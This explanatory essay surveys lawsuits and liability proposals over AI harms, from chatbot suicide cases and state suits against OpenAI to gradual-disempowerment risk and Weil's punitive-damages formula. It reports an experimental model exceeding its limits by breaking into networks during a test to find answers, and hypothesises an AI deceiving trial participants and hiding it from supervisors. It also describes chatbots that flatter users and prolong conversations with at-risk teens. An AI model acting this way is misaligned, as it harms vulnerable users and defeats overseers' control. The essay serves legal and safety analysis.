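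By the time Congress passed the 2009 tobacco law, the tobacco companies' own documents had discredited them, the largest company wanted federal rules, and the 1998 settlement had dealt with the states' claims. Congress could therefore regulate cigarettes without first deciding how much the companies owed. The asbestos bill failed partly because Congress had to settle that question for thousands of companies and their insurers.

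Oil companies, like gun makers, have loyal supporters in Congress and customers who depend on the product, but they also have embarrassing documents, as the tobacco companies did. If the Supreme Court rules broadly against Boulder, the companies will hardly need the Cruz and Hageman bill. If Boulder wins, the bill's supporters can point to dozens of suits that are free to go ahead, much as the gun industry pointed to the suits against it in 2005.

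## What have the first lawsuits against AI companies shown?

Congress has not given AI companies the protection from lawsuits that it gave gun makers. Families began suing over chatbots in October 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. None of their suits seems to have reached a verdict, but so far they have led to some early rulings, a few private settlements and possibly some changes to the products.

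### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app that lets people chat with fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, grew attached to some of them, withdrew from his family and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. She alleged that the app lacked proper safeguards and did not respond adequately when her son mentioned harming himself, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

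In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app had contributed to Sewell's death. Courts do not generally treat words or ideas as products, and have rejected suits over the game Dungeons & Dragons for that reason. But Conway reasoned that failing to check users' ages and giving the characters human mannerisms were design choices, and she treated Character.AI as a product for the claims about those choices.

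Conway also let claims against Google continue. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology and computing power for the app even though its own staff had studied the dangers. Google could pay a judgment that might bankrupt a start-up.

The trial was due in November 2026, but in January the defendants settled with Garcia and with the families in four other cases. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) describes a settlement in principle that still needed final terms and a court's approval. The parties did not announce what the families would receive or whether Character.AI had promised any changes. The company and the plaintiffs' lawyers said in a press statement that they would work together on youth safety, but that statement isn't enforceable in court. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review Conway's ruling, which other judges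 need not follow.

### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. On November 6, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, which had also brought the Garcia case, filed seven more suits in California. Four concern people aged 17 to 48 who died by suicide, and the other three involve survivors who say they suffered delusions or other psychological harm.

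The suits focus on GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT from 2024. In one, the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin allege that the upgrade to GPT-4o caused his mental illness and death, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). The lawyers say the chatbot remembered intimate details, imitated human empathy, agreed with users too readily and pressed them to keep talking.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the first eight suits claim negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite California's laws on involuntary manslaughter and on deliberately encouraging suicide. The suicide law may be hard to apply because the lawyers would have to show that a company can deliberately encourage someone through software whose replies nobody wrote in advance.

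In February 2026 a judge combined twelve cases in San Francisco under a state procedure similar to a federal MDL. OpenAI supported the request to combine them and the Raine family opposed it, according to the order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). The Raines had sued first and had the most to lose, because the order paused every case until a new judge took over.

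Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated cases before him by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of the newer cases, Charbel Habib of Lebanon sued over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that plaintiffs' lawyers could end up destroying the AI industry, or that early wins like Garcia's could prove to be false hope. OpenAI is a long way from being destroyed. If all 33 cases ended in $6 million awards, like the one against Meta and YouTube, the total would be $198 million, about 0.02 percent of the company's value of more than $850 billion. Punitive damages could make the total much larger, and a smaller company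 would be easier to bankrupt.

Other suits concern people who never used the chatbot. A man killed his mother and then himself. Her estate has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, and his estate has sued the company in federal court. Courthouse News reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case and accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law on that question.

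Courts can act much faster when the request is narrow. That same month, a woman who feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence asked a San Francisco judge to keep him off it. Within days, the judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

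### What the states took from the Meta case

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Canadian province of British Columbia followed in September, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. The US Federal Trade Commission began asking seven companies about chatbots and children in September 2025. It has since subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News.

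Much of the eight states' case against OpenAI resembles their case against Meta, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The main accusation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and of using flattery and imitated emotion to keep people engaged. The states filed separately but use the same lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical.

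The Florida Attorney General (2026) brings ten claims against OpenAI, four of them under the state's law against unfair and deceptive practices. The others include negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The strength of the deception claims depends on what OpenAI said. Its assurance that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is specific enough to test. Its stated mission of benefiting humanity is probably too vague, because courts usually excuse general boasts. Florida also complains that OpenAI's advertisements don't mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes, although the app itself carries a notice about them.

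The remedies Florida seeks are also familiar: damages, money to abate the nuisance, limits on collecting data from children under 13, and up to $10,000 for each willful violation. The state alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 30,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $300 million. Florida does not ask for anything as specific as Meta's two-hour limit, which was negotiated.

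Florida's arguments about testing are more unusual. It treats inadequate safety testing as both an unfair practice and negligence. It also argues that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer by listening to its scientists and keeping the safety teams it dissolved. This stretches the idea of a design defect, since a safety team is part of the company, not the chatbot. Florida also cites OpenAI's own warnings about human extinction to argue that the product's dangers outweigh its benefits. It does not ask for a particular testing program. An order to stop the practices it lists would in effect require adequate testing, but the judge would have to decide what is adequate.

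The eight states also sued over AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to several computer networks during a cybersecurity test. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general, including Florida's, wrote to Altman in August. According to Iowa's summary of the letter, they wanted OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it showed it could run them responsibly.

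Six of those 15 states sued in October, and Iowa included a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The Meta litigation had no close equivalent, because Iowa's claim concerns what a company does before a product reaches its customers. The claim also shows that asking for more testing is not enough, since a careless test can itself do damage.

### What the two sides dispute

Strict product liability applies only to products, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. If judges agree with OpenAI, the families will have to rely on claims such as negligence. The families rely on the same distinction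 as Conway and object to design choices instead of ChatGPT's words.

Even if ChatGPT is a product, plaintiffs may have to show that a safer design was feasible. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words. This makes a defect in the model hard to identify, but plaintiffs can more easily challenge a feature built around the model. For example, users can turn off ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, so OpenAI can hardly argue that a version without this feature was impossible.

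OpenAI also blames misuse. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, it said Adam had broken its terms, which require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. It added that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Cigarette makers similarly blamed smokers, but the argument is weaker against a 16-year-old. The referrals could also hurt OpenAI, because they suggest its system had detected the danger and kept the conversation going.

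The widow of a victim of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI answers that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense will depend largely on what the gunman typed to ChatGPT. Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting in April 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

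Causation is probably the hardest thing for the families to prove. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act and held others liable only in special circumstances, such as when a hospital has custody of a patient. Conway found no support for Character.AI having that kind of control over Sewell, but held that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk, which was enough for a duty of care.

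The number of deaths is weak evidence of general causation. The plaintiffs' lawyers put ChatGPT's weekly American users at 67.7 million in August 2025. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so if users resemble everyone else, roughly 9,500 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. ChatGPT may also help some people and harm others, so the overall rate could stay the same or fall even if some families had a valid claim.

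The families have chat logs, which can show how someone's state of mind changed, what the chatbot answered and how long the conversation continued. This is much better evidence of specific causation than an asbestos worker's memory of a brand of insulation. The logs can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, but California's substantial-factor test may not require that proof.

The companies also rely on the First Amendment. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that Character.AI invoked its users' right to receive speech, which lets a court avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its makers are speaking. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert this right. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", because the company had compared it with video games and social media without explaining why those comparisons were valid.

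AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the ruling mistaken, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, calls the court's analysis cursory. The critics are probably right that courts will protect at least some chatbot output, since people ask chatbots about politics and religion. That would not settle every claim, because requiring age checks restricts much less speech than limiting what a chatbot may discuss. In the Florida State case, the widow argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

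Section 230 should protect chatbot companies less than it protected social media companies, because chatbots compose their own replies. A company could argue that the replies derive from other people's writing and the user's prompts. But Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that the law would not protect text an AI generates, and Character.AI did not use this defense when it asked Conway to dismiss the case.

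### Did the suits change the products?

Character.AI and OpenAI have both made their chatbots more restrictive for teenagers since the first suits:

| Date | Change | Recent lawsuits | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line | Garcia, the same month | Press coverage |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for users under 18 | Two Texas families, the same week | Press coverage |
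| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made GPT-4o too flattering | None over a death | Users' complaints |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | Raine, the month before | Senate hearing and federal inquiry |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for users under 18 | Several families | Senate bill and a new California law |
| January 2026 | ChatGPT begins estimating ages and giving likely minors a restricted version | Seven suits in November | OpenAI had announced the plan in September |
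| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Same seven suits | Few users still chose it |

The timing suggests the lawsuits influenced the companies. OpenAI announced its parental controls a week after the Raines sued. Character.AI gave up a whole group of customers while defending several cases, a larger concession than the cigarette makers offered in forty years of suits by smokers.

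But the same events attracted reporters, regulators and legislators. Garcia and Adam Raine's father both testified at the Senate hearing in September 2025, so the suits may have worked partly through political pressure. The companies may already have been preparing some of the changes. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, four months before the Raines sued, which shows that user complaints can be enough to prompt a change. Meta restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers in 2025 after Reuters reported on its internal rules, although it was already facing the states' suits over Instagram. To separate these influences, researchers would need a similar company that got the same publicity but faced no lawsuits.

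Adding safeguards does not prove that a product is safe. Mathias Habib died in April 2026, seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls and three months after it began estimating users' ages. His father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts.

### Cases that come with a transcript

The claims are spreading beyond suicide and violence. In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Unlike the child beside the busy road, who had only a diagnosis, he and most of the other private plaintiffs can identify the product, the injured person and the period, and can show a judge what the chatbot wrote.

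Florida's complaint also alleges a much more diffuse harm, that ChatGPT has weakened its users' critical thinking. Suppose a student writes worse essays after three years of asking ChatGPT for help. She may have thousands of conversations on record, but none would show the decline. She may also have used other chatbots, and nobody can say how well she would have written without chatbots.

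## Which gradual AI harms could a court recognise?

The student whose essays get worse has suffered a gradual AI harm, one that accumulates through ordinary use and many small decisions rather than a single accident. To win in court, she would need an injury that the law recognizes, a defendant responsible for it, proof of causation, a baseline showing how well she would have written otherwise, and a remedy that a judge could supervise. Some researchers think such harms could add up to a catastrophe, so it matters how many of them courts could deal with along the way.

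### How small harms could add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilization. In a decisive catastrophe, a very powerful AI system causes this abruptly. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust until they collapse under a shock they could once have absorbed. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. An example set in 2040 combines manipulation, hacking, surveillance and the loss of nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs.

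*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system tries to take it. In its account, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, elections and consumer choice may continue, but companies and governments will have less reason to care about the results. Governments that rely on oil revenue already tend to answer less to their citizens. Competition would push companies and governments to hand over more decisions to AI, and a company that grew rich this way could lobby against laws meant to stop the handover.

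The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the companies and computers after wages disappeared, so they would receive the income, and governments could tax it. It argues that a few people would more likely end up with most of the power, unless AI systems fail to do what their owners want. It adds that a slow problem gives people time to respond. This is a good answer to the claim that everyone would lose control, but it offers little comfort to someone who lives on wages. Ownership also depends on governments that protect it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to become less responsive.

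*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes both papers for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who are losing jobs or influence usually organize, vote and protest. They also sue, so the later stages are less plausible if courts handle the early harms well.

### Emotional dependence

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly varied whether participants typed or spoke and what they talked about. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialized less. But participants chose how long to spend, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and the average participant used it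 for little more than five minutes a day, so we can learn little from it about a teenager who uses one for hours.

A product liability case needs evidence about a particular design, and Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) provide some in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model internally to make it warmer and more personal, or colder, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. For comparison, another 1,506 people had only one conversation. People with the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to mental or social health. The trial is good evidence that a design choice can cause attachment, but neither attachment nor a missing benefit is a legal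 injury.

Longer studies provide weaker evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63 percent who dropped out, but they could not randomly assign people to a year of companionship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day randomized trial that compared a chatbot with word games among 183 people. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness, and the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

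American courts usually allow claims for purely emotional harm only in limited situations, such as a narrow escape from physical injury, so loneliness would probably not qualify. A claim based on a diagnosed illness has a better chance, and courts already recognize suicide as an injury, which is why the existing chatbot suits concern the most severe cases. The user's medical history can serve as a baseline, and judges know how to supervise age checks and time limits.

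### Lost skills

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. The doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the centers introduced an AI tool that points out growths. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of patients they examined without the tool.

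*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the main criticisms. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and the doctors did not find significantly fewer adenomas per examination.

A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after use of a similar tool. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before using the tool and 27.2 percent after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A fall as steep as the Polish one is just outside the range that fits the Norwegian data, although the two studies counted different growths. The tool had not improved the experienced doctors' results in Norway, so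 they may have had little reason to rely on it.

Suppose, though, that lost skill caused the whole Polish decline, and that 40 of every 100 patients had an adenoma. The doctors would have missed 11.6 of them before the decline and 17.6 after it. Lost skill would explain 6 of every 17.6 misses, or 34 percent, so no individual patient could meet the more-likely-than-not test. The patient would also have to sue the doctor or the hospital, since nobody was using the AI tool during the examination.

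AI may be keeping students from fully acquiring skills. *Brainrot* (2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI help understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was removed. How much they had reasoned for themselves mattered more than how often they had asked for help.

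A court would have trouble treating a student's failure to learn because of a chatbot as an injury. In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), a high school graduate who read at about a fifth-grade level sued the schools that had taught him. A California appeals court rejected the claim because it saw no workable standard for careful teaching, and because children fail to learn for many reasons outside a school's control. A student suing a chatbot company would face the same objections, as well as the further problem that the company never promised to educate her.

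She would also lack a baseline for measuring her loss. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines lost skill as the gap between how well people decide without AI after using it and how well they would have decided had they never used it. Researchers can estimate that gap for a group by randomly withholding AI from some people, but nobody can observe it for one student.

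### Lost jobs and wages

Payroll records are the clearest evidence of what is happening to jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, through June 2026. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, so the data show no sign yet of the general displacement that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

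The economists call their findings descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they account for education, the two groups of occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. The think tank EIG (2026) called an earlier estimate of 16 percent a flawed diagnosis of young workers' real difficulties. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer one rival explanation, high interest rates, by noting that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

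Workers who lose wages because of AI might not win compensation even with perfect evidence of causation. Under the economic loss rule, negligence law rarely compensates financial harm that comes without an injury to the plaintiff's body or property. A gas storage well near Los Angeles leaked for almost four months from October 2015, and thousands of households moved out. Local businesses sued the gas company over lost customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court ruled against them, partly because it could find no sensible way to limit who could sue. If a restaurant could sue, so could its suppliers, and their suppliers in turn. Wages lost to AI would cause further losses through the economy in the same way.

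The rule has exceptions and does not block claims for fraud or breach of contract. But taking a competitor's income is normally not even a legal wrong. In 1410, schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school had forced them to cut their fees, and the court held they had no claim. Courts still follow the principle, because otherwise the maker of any cheaper or better product would owe money to everyone who had sold the old one.

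Competitors have to pay if they use someone else's property unlawfully. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. An illustrator who lost commissions to an AI image generator would similarly need to claim that her own pictures were used unlawfully, because losing commissions is not enough to support a claim.

Most of the gap for young workers comes from reduced hiring, not dismissals. Unlike a dismissed worker, who knows who her employer was, a graduate doesn't know which company would have hired her, and no company had a duty to. If employers would have hired 100 graduates but hired only 81, nobody can say which of the other applicants would have got the other 19 jobs.

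### Public information

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, fake images and personalized propaganda eventually make rational public debate almost impossible. There are few good measurements of how far this has gone, partly because people disagree about how good public information was before. Counting articles written by AI would not measure the harm, since many of them are accurate.

The closest large measurement comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used software to rate 1.5 million private conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming an elaborate belief that others were persecuting them. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. If the rate were one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations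 a day would have 50,000 severe cases daily. But the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, because they could rarely see what a user went on to believe or do.

Defamation law protects people from some false statements about themselves, so a man whom a chatbot wrongly calls a criminal can sue, although he has to prove fault. A voter has no comparable claim when the people around him are badly informed, and the First Amendment protects much false speech about public affairs.

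Public nuisance is the closest legal fit for the spread of AI-generated falsehoods, but courts have not generally recognized a public right to accurate information, and Maryland's highest court declined to extend nuisance even to the dispensing of opioids. It is also unclear whom to sue, because one person may ask for a false story, one company's model may write it and another company's platform may spread it. A judge could order a company to stop misdescribing its own product, and perhaps to label AI-made images, but could not supervise the accuracy of public debate.

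### Human influence over institutions

Human influence has no standard unit, but one possible indicator is the share of national income that goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues note that this share has stayed close to 60 percent in the United States for over a century, so a steep fall would be a warning.

Sharma and colleagues measured something narrower, whether individuals hand over their own decisions. Some users apparently sent romantic messages exactly as Claude wrote them, and some later regretted messages it had drafted. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such problems seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who left ratings might explain this. Users rated these conversations higher than average. People may therefore give up control willingly, but these data cannot show whether a ministry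 or a bank has done so.

A lawsuit over the general loss of influence would probably fail at the start, because a loss that everyone shares equally does not usually give anyone standing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent or defining event behind it. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) considers causation spread across many people to be the main difficulty even for ordinary accidents. If a benefits office lets software decide its cases, the developer, the office and the legislature that cut the office's staff have all contributed, and each may have acted lawfully.

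Courts can still deal with particular automated decisions. Houston's school district used a private company's secret formula to rate its teachers, who could not check their scores. In 2017 a federal judge let them sue for a violation of their constitutional right to fair procedure, and the district then agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The agreement protected people with an identifiable injury, but their claim was based on constitutional law instead of tort law.

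| Harm | Recognized injury | Defendant | Causation | Baseline | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | If it leads to illness or death | Chatbot developer | Possible in individual cases | User's earlier health | Damages, age checks, time limits |
| Lost skills | Mainly when a third party is hurt | Usually a doctor, hospital or employer | Studies conflict | Skill without AI, rarely known | Damages for the third party |
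| Lost jobs and wages | Rarely | No one with a duty to hire | Disputed, and only for groups | Less exposed workers | No practical order on hiring |
| Degraded public information | Defamation and similar wrongs | Users, platforms and developers | Very hard to prove | None agreed | Corrections, perhaps labels |
| Lost influence over institutions | Only for particular decisions | Often a public agency | Spread over many actors | None agreed | Review of the decision |

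Only severe emotional dependence comes close to meeting all five requirements. The harms that matter most to Kasirzadeh and to Kulveit and colleagues are near the bottom of the table.

### Products that change faster than lawsuits

Social media was the fastest of the five earlier harms to go from a credible warning to a large settlement, and it took about five years. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 21 months, from May 2024 to February 2026, and no jury had heard a case about it by the time OpenAI retired it.

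Retiring a model does not end liability for the injuries it caused, but a court order to change one of its features would come too late once the model is retired. Its successors may also behave differently. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that their tendency to seek a relationship with the user rose by almost one point a year on a 10-point scale. At that pace, this tendency would increase by nearly three points during a three-year lawsuit.

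Rapid adoption also makes evidence harder to get. Epidemiologists could compare smokers with millions of nonsmokers. But ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by 2025, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers used AI. If a loss of skill takes ten years to appear, there may be few people left who never used AI, and they will probably differ from everyone else in other ways.

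### What plaintiffs have in their favor

Asbestos claimants had to trace thousands of companies, while a handful of developers supply most of the leading AI models. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) proposes market-share liability for AI harms that appear years later, when a victim can no longer tell whose system caused them. That would help someone who had used several chatbots. But courts have mostly limited the rule to interchangeable products, and Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that chatbots differ in ways that affect users.

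Detailed logs are a bigger advantage. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations for a pattern that no single user would have noticed, and a court can give plaintiffs similar access. In late 2025, a federal judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to turn over 20 million anonymized conversations. With records from before and after a design change, experts could test whether the change had made users more dependent. They would still need medical records to show that anyone became ill, and users who never sued have a reasonable claim to privacy.

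AI companies have also published some of the warnings. In March 2025, five months before the Raine family sued, OpenAI's researchers helped report the link between heavy use and dependence. Such warnings make it harder for a company to call a harm unforeseeable. Lior argues that courts should ask whether a company could foresee the general kind of failure, not the exact way it happened. However, if companies learn that their studies will be used against them, they may do fewer, as DuPont did with PFOA.

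### Harm that nobody could compensate

A lawsuit can succeed even when the injury is permanent. Courts award money for deaths and lost limbs, although money cannot restore either. Compensation fails when nobody can pay, when the people who should receive it are dead, or when no court can enforce the judgment.

The first limit would be the developer's ability to pay. Even a developer worth $850 billion could not pay full damages for a disaster that cost trillions, and it would pay nothing if the harm ended civilization.

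Courts could also weaken long before that. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to increasingly help draft and interpret laws, and perhaps decide cases, which could make the legal system too complex for ordinary people to use. A government that no longer depended on its citizens' work would also have less reason to enforce judgments in their favor. This is speculative, and AI could instead make lawyers cheaper and courts quicker. But a company that expected courts to be weaker in twenty years would already have less reason to fear lawsuits over harms that take that long to appear.

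An accumulative AI catastrophe would develop through many smaller injuries, and courts can compensate some of these while the courts still work well. That would give developers a reason to prevent such injuries, but probably too weak a one, because a family's damages reflect what the family lost and not the injury's small contribution to a later collapse.

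## Could different liability rules constrain AI before the harm is done?

Courts award damages only for the harm that happened, even when worse harm was possible. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, wants to change that for AI. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes strict liability for the most advanced systems, a new kind of punitive damages, and compulsory insurance.

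### Paying for a disaster that didn't happen

American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which can hurt people even when everyone is careful. Weil would extend it to training and deploying AI systems whose behavior their developers cannot reliably predict or control. A plaintiff would then not have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer had failed to take.

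Strict liability does little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the developer or leave no courts to sue in. Weil would therefore make the developer pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases it can afford. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

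Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

punitive damages = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, which is $2 billion in the example. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is the expected total of such damages for everyone. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the larger danger. If precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only a tenth, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all the injuries.

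Suppose the system deceived only 50 of the participants and gave the other 50 the wrong dose because of an arithmetic error. Preventing deception would do more to avert a catastrophe than preventing such errors, so EP might be 1 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, with an average of 0.6. Each deceived participant would then receive $33.3 million and each of the others $6.7 million, for the same total of $2 billion.

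Developers would also have to carry liability insurance, with higher coverage for more dangerous systems. Insurers would charge for the risk from the day of deployment. A developer that could not afford a policy or raise enough money from investors to cover its own liability could not deploy the system.

Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages are constitutional. The award in the example is 200 times the ordinary damages. A statute could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness but not the constitutional limit. The award also depends heavily on the size of the risk, which nobody knows how to measure. If the risk were 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the award would fall to $2 million. Weil answers that regulators have to estimate the same risk, and have to do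 it before a failure has provided evidence about it.

### Why the proposal needs warning cases

Under this plan, a developer pays for the risk of a larger harm only if a case over a smaller harm comes first. In comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that the plan would not work very well if developers expected such cases to be rare.

If the developer in the example sees only a 10 percent chance that the trial will go wrong in this way, it expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Making up the difference would take $20 billion in punitive damages, a correction much like the damages multiplier for companies that often escape suit. The formula gives that total if CT is the harm the developer should have expected at the time of deployment. But Weil suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did, which leaves out the correction.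 Developers could also train away the failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely.

OpenAI's accidental hacking of other companies in July 2026 is close to the kind of warning Weil has in mind. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) notes that the known theft was fairly harmless, because the model was looking for the answers to a test. But OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible for one of the breaches, and a similar failure could have exposed much more sensitive data. Porcaro considers this a good case for strict liability, but acknowledges that courts have traditionally reserved the rule for activities that risk physical harm.

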